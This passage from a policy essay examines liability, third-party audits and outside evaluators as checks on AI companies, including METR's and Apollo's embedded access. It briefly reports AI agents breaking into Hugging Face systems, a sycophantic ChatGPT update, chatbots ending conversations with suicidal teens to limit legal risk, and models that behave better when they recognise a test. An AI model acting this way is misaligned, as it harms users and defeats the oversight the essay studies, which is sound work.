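To get round this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small AI accident could easily have been a disaster. Suppose 100 minor accidents happen, on average, for every disaster costing $100 billion. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident would make companies pay for the risk of disaster in advance, while they still have money. But the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would have capped them at under $30 million in Kaley's case. A legislature would probably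 have to change the rules, and courts would have to judge how close each accident came to disaster.

A second objection is that fear of lawsuits keeps useful products off the market. In the 1980s, for example, lawsuits drove several American makers of childhood vaccines out of the business, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without a trial. A company pays for the harm its product does but collects only part of the benefit, so it may withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. Similarly, if talking to a suicidal teenager creates a legal risk, the easiest way for a company to limit it is to have its chatbot end the conversation, even though some teenagers have nobody else to talk to at that hour. A rule that compared the chatbot with a safer feasible design would give companies less reason to do this than one that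 punished every bad outcome.

The most awkward objection for AI companies is that lawsuits can discourage them from keeping records. Michigan Public reports that Kaley's lawyers showed the jury a Meta document about attracting children as "tweens" in order to succeed with teenagers. A company lawyer could conclude from this that staff should write less down, or that researchers should not study a harm unless the company intends to fix it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had no test result that plaintiffs could use against it.

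The law partly removes the temptation to avoid evidence of harm. A company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit risks heavy penalties. A plaintiff who relies on strict liability for a defective design doesn't have to prove that anyone knew of the danger, and a negligent company is liable for harm from dangers it should have known about. But punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which usually comes from the company's own files, so a company that never looked for the harm will often escape punitive damages. Courts could reduce that advantage by treating a missing test as a sign of carelessness, but only if an outsider can say which tests a careful company would have run.

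## External audit and outside testing

An external audit is a check of a company's conduct or products by people outside its management. To change a decision, auditors need access to the evidence and the skill to understand it. They can say which tests a careful company would have run only if they have seen how careful companies work. They must also be able to publish unfavorable findings without losing their income. Even then, a company can ignore them unless a regulator, a customer or somebody else penalizes it for doing so.

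Auditors of technology companies have mostly had little independence, and their findings have had few consequences. The best evidence on how much these weaknesses matter comes from factories in India.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules required an audit team to have four members with relevant degrees, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But a full audit cost around 40,000 rupees, and factories paid only about 24,000 on average. Auditors and factory managers told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

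Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. They studied 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
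- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

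Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with about 6% under the new system. J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded, gives figures for particulates (the fine dust in smoke) in its summary *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the particulate limit, when 59% did.

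The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for large breaches.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules, so differences in character between auditors can't explain the result. Few studies separate values from incentives so cleanly, although this one is about auditors, not chief executives.

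The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a well-paid auditor could still take bribes. And if factories hired their own auditors, the auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally checked their work.

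The bonus for accuracy was probably too small to persuade auditors to do the work properly on its own. It raised an auditor's fee by at most 17,500 rupees, while doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the figures. The auditors may also have feared losing the work, or been willing to do it honestly once someone covered the cost.

### Audits that the platforms pay for

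The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a yearly audit. As under Gujarat's old system, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The law limits the conflict of interest by barring auditors who sold the platform related services in the previous year, banning fees that depend on the result, and requiring auditors to step down after ten years. But nobody routinely repeats a sample of the auditor's tests.

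These auditors were much less lenient than Gujarat's. Most of the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, gave a negative overall opinion, partly because failing a single duty was enough to produce one. Auditors could check precise duties fairly easily, such as whether a platform kept a searchable archive of its advertisements. It was harder to judge whether a platform had taken reasonable steps against a risk, and for this they often relied on benchmarks the platform had supplied. Some auditors gave no conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating.

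A platform that gets a negative audit opinion has a month to explain how it will fix the faults, or why it won't, but it isn't fined automatically. In December 2023, before any of these audits existed, the Commission opened the case that led to X's €120 million fine. The audits also didn't get X to mention Grok in its risk reports, although auditors are supposed to check how platforms assess their risks.

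American privacy settlements have long relied on paid assessors. In 2012 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers judged Google's privacy controls effective. That summer Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. A Stanford graduate student had discovered the tracking without inside access. PricewaterhouseCoopers also found Facebook's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

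Twitter's assessors may have been looking at the wrong thing. The 2011 order required an outside assessment of the company's information security programme every two years, according to X Corp.'s petition. While Twitter was misusing people's phone numbers for advertising, an assessor could still find that the programme kept hackers out.

The FTC later tightened the terms in Facebook's 2019 order, under which the agency approves the assessor and the assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme. It proposed barring Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that no material gaps remained.

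This plan would have let an outside assessor delay a release. Meta went to court to block it, and the rule does not appear to have taken effect. Still, an assessor the company paid had reported serious faults once a regulator could reject the choice of assessor and demand real checks. Auditors paid by the company therefore don't always write favorable reports, though the experience in Gujarat suggests it is safer not to let the company pay them.

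### What outsiders could see of AI models

Two government bodies test AI models before release. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Both have depended on voluntary agreements with developers. The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The testers prompt the model, sometimes in a version without its usual safeguards, and report what they find to the company. Neither government gave its testers the power to delay a release.

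Outside testers can improve a product. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Together the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways round its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI already had good reason to fix these faults and only needed to learn of them. Outside testers have much less influence when fixing a fault would mean giving up a profitable launch.

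Private evaluators also depended on what companies chose to show them. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to take the reviewers' word that a harsher review would also have been published.

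Testing also often came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. An evaluator who only sends questions to the model can't check this coverage.

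The companies have been slow to accept routine outside checks. In August 2025 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, still described using them "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, which sets out its members' practices. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators of the most capable models but doesn't define the term.

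### Employee-level access

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on the same day.

Anthropic had begun to keep its promise by 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations.

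| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | six people, no announced end date | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff; Apollo mostly to pre-approved people |
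| Publication | no veto, but Anthropic can demand cuts in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo: OpenAI can ask for cuts of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. That matters because staff often discuss a worry there before anyone writes a formal report. For example, the team that disliked the flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 raised the problem in internal messages.

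Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This restriction is reasonable in that an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip, but it gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo won the right to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

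The other assessments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests detect faults such as deception. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

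In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with choosing good partners and inviting them voluntarily, but thinks it has not kept Altman's promise. A few weeks of access to selected material is less than an employee gets. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilot could still grow into what Altman promised.

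*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give companies such time, because publishing a flaw at once helps attackers. The same delay would be harder to justify if assessors found that managers had ignored a warning, or if OpenAI could release the model while the public waited for the report.

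### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a second review, this time with access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

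METR could say this publicly and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, but it could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. Its judgement also appeared almost four months after the date of the models it covered, which is a long delay when one company rarely leads another by more than a few months.

The disagreement may still have had some effect. NPR reports that a related METR finding about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run later that month. Nobody outside the company can tell whether METR's findings influenced that decision.

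### Giving an outsider the power to stop

Amodei compared his plan to banking, where officials work inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows a gap in the plan, because an evaluator who can only publish lacks a bank supervisor's protection and powers. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement, and the supervisor can go from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend.

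One proposal would place a permanent team inside each company, paid for from a fund to which all the companies contribute. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set amount of computing, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. The chief executive could not dismiss the person with this power.

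Other proposals give outsiders less power. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, detailed reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Leicht, in *send them in*, wants the government to be able to send investigators into a company after an incident, and also wants a few outsiders stationed there permanently to read internal messages and question executives.

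| Proposal | Who watches | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | outside evaluators whom the company hosts | publish and escalate |
| Leicht | a permanent outside team, and government investigators after an incident | report what happened and what must change |
| FTC plan for Meta, 2023 | a paid assessor whom the FTC approves | withhold the confirmation that a launch needs |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | a supervisor with pooled funding | stop training, release or the use of agents |

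A supervisor with the power to stop releases will sometimes stop safe ones. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 200 planned releases are dangerous. The supervisor's tests catch 9 of them but also raise a false alarm for 10% of the 190 safe ones. That makes 28 stops, of which 19, about two thirds, are mistakes. Two-week stops may be justified if they catch nine dangerous models, but if each stop lasts a year, companies will fight every one and the public will lose useful products. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want emergency stops to be short and open to fast appeal, with only the independent body able to extend them.

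A more basic weakness of supervision by contract is that a company can leave, and it is most likely to leave when being told to stop threatens years of work. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and want investors, insurers and cloud providers to insist on supervision until a law requires it. They cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that, before the United States had a central bank, examined its own members and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion was a real sanction because the banks needed each other, but AI companies need each other much less.

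Outside evaluators could restrain companies even without the power to stop them. In the earlier example of two companies choosing whether to race or wait, leaders who care somewhat about harm will wait if they trust the other to do the same. An evaluator at both companies could create that trust by confirming that each is keeping its promise, though this would not restrain a leader who gives no weight to harm. Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step in making any agreement to slow down verifiable, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

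### Too few auditors, and most of them guests

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 18 audit firms worked under random assignment. Only a handful of groups can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they already struggle to keep up, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Choosing auditors at random from three or four groups would do little to make them independent if the groups all came from the same circle.

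SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a company might have to decline to audit it. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

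METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which is some evidence against the charge that it can't be independent. It has also said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing. Its ties to the industry come partly from its need for expertise, because the people who can understand a training run have often worked on one.

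Some of the others face a sharper conflict of interest because of money. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. An assessor that hopes for such an offer has a good reason to please the potential buyer. Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

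Companies have good reasons to hide customers' data and the details of how they build their models, but this secrecy makes outside tests harder to judge, because readers of a redacted report can't check the reasoning. A partial remedy, modelled on Gujarat's repeat readings, is for a second team to redo a random sample of the first team's tests, with the same access and without warning. This would catch careless or lenient evaluators without revealing secrets to the public. It would work less well against models that recognise a test and behave better during it, since they might fool both teams.

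Access also depends on the company's goodwill because, as Axios notes, developers work with outside safety testers voluntarily. METR can't replace Anthropic's board or fine the company. If a future chief executive ended the arrangement, METR could do little except tell the public that it had lost access.
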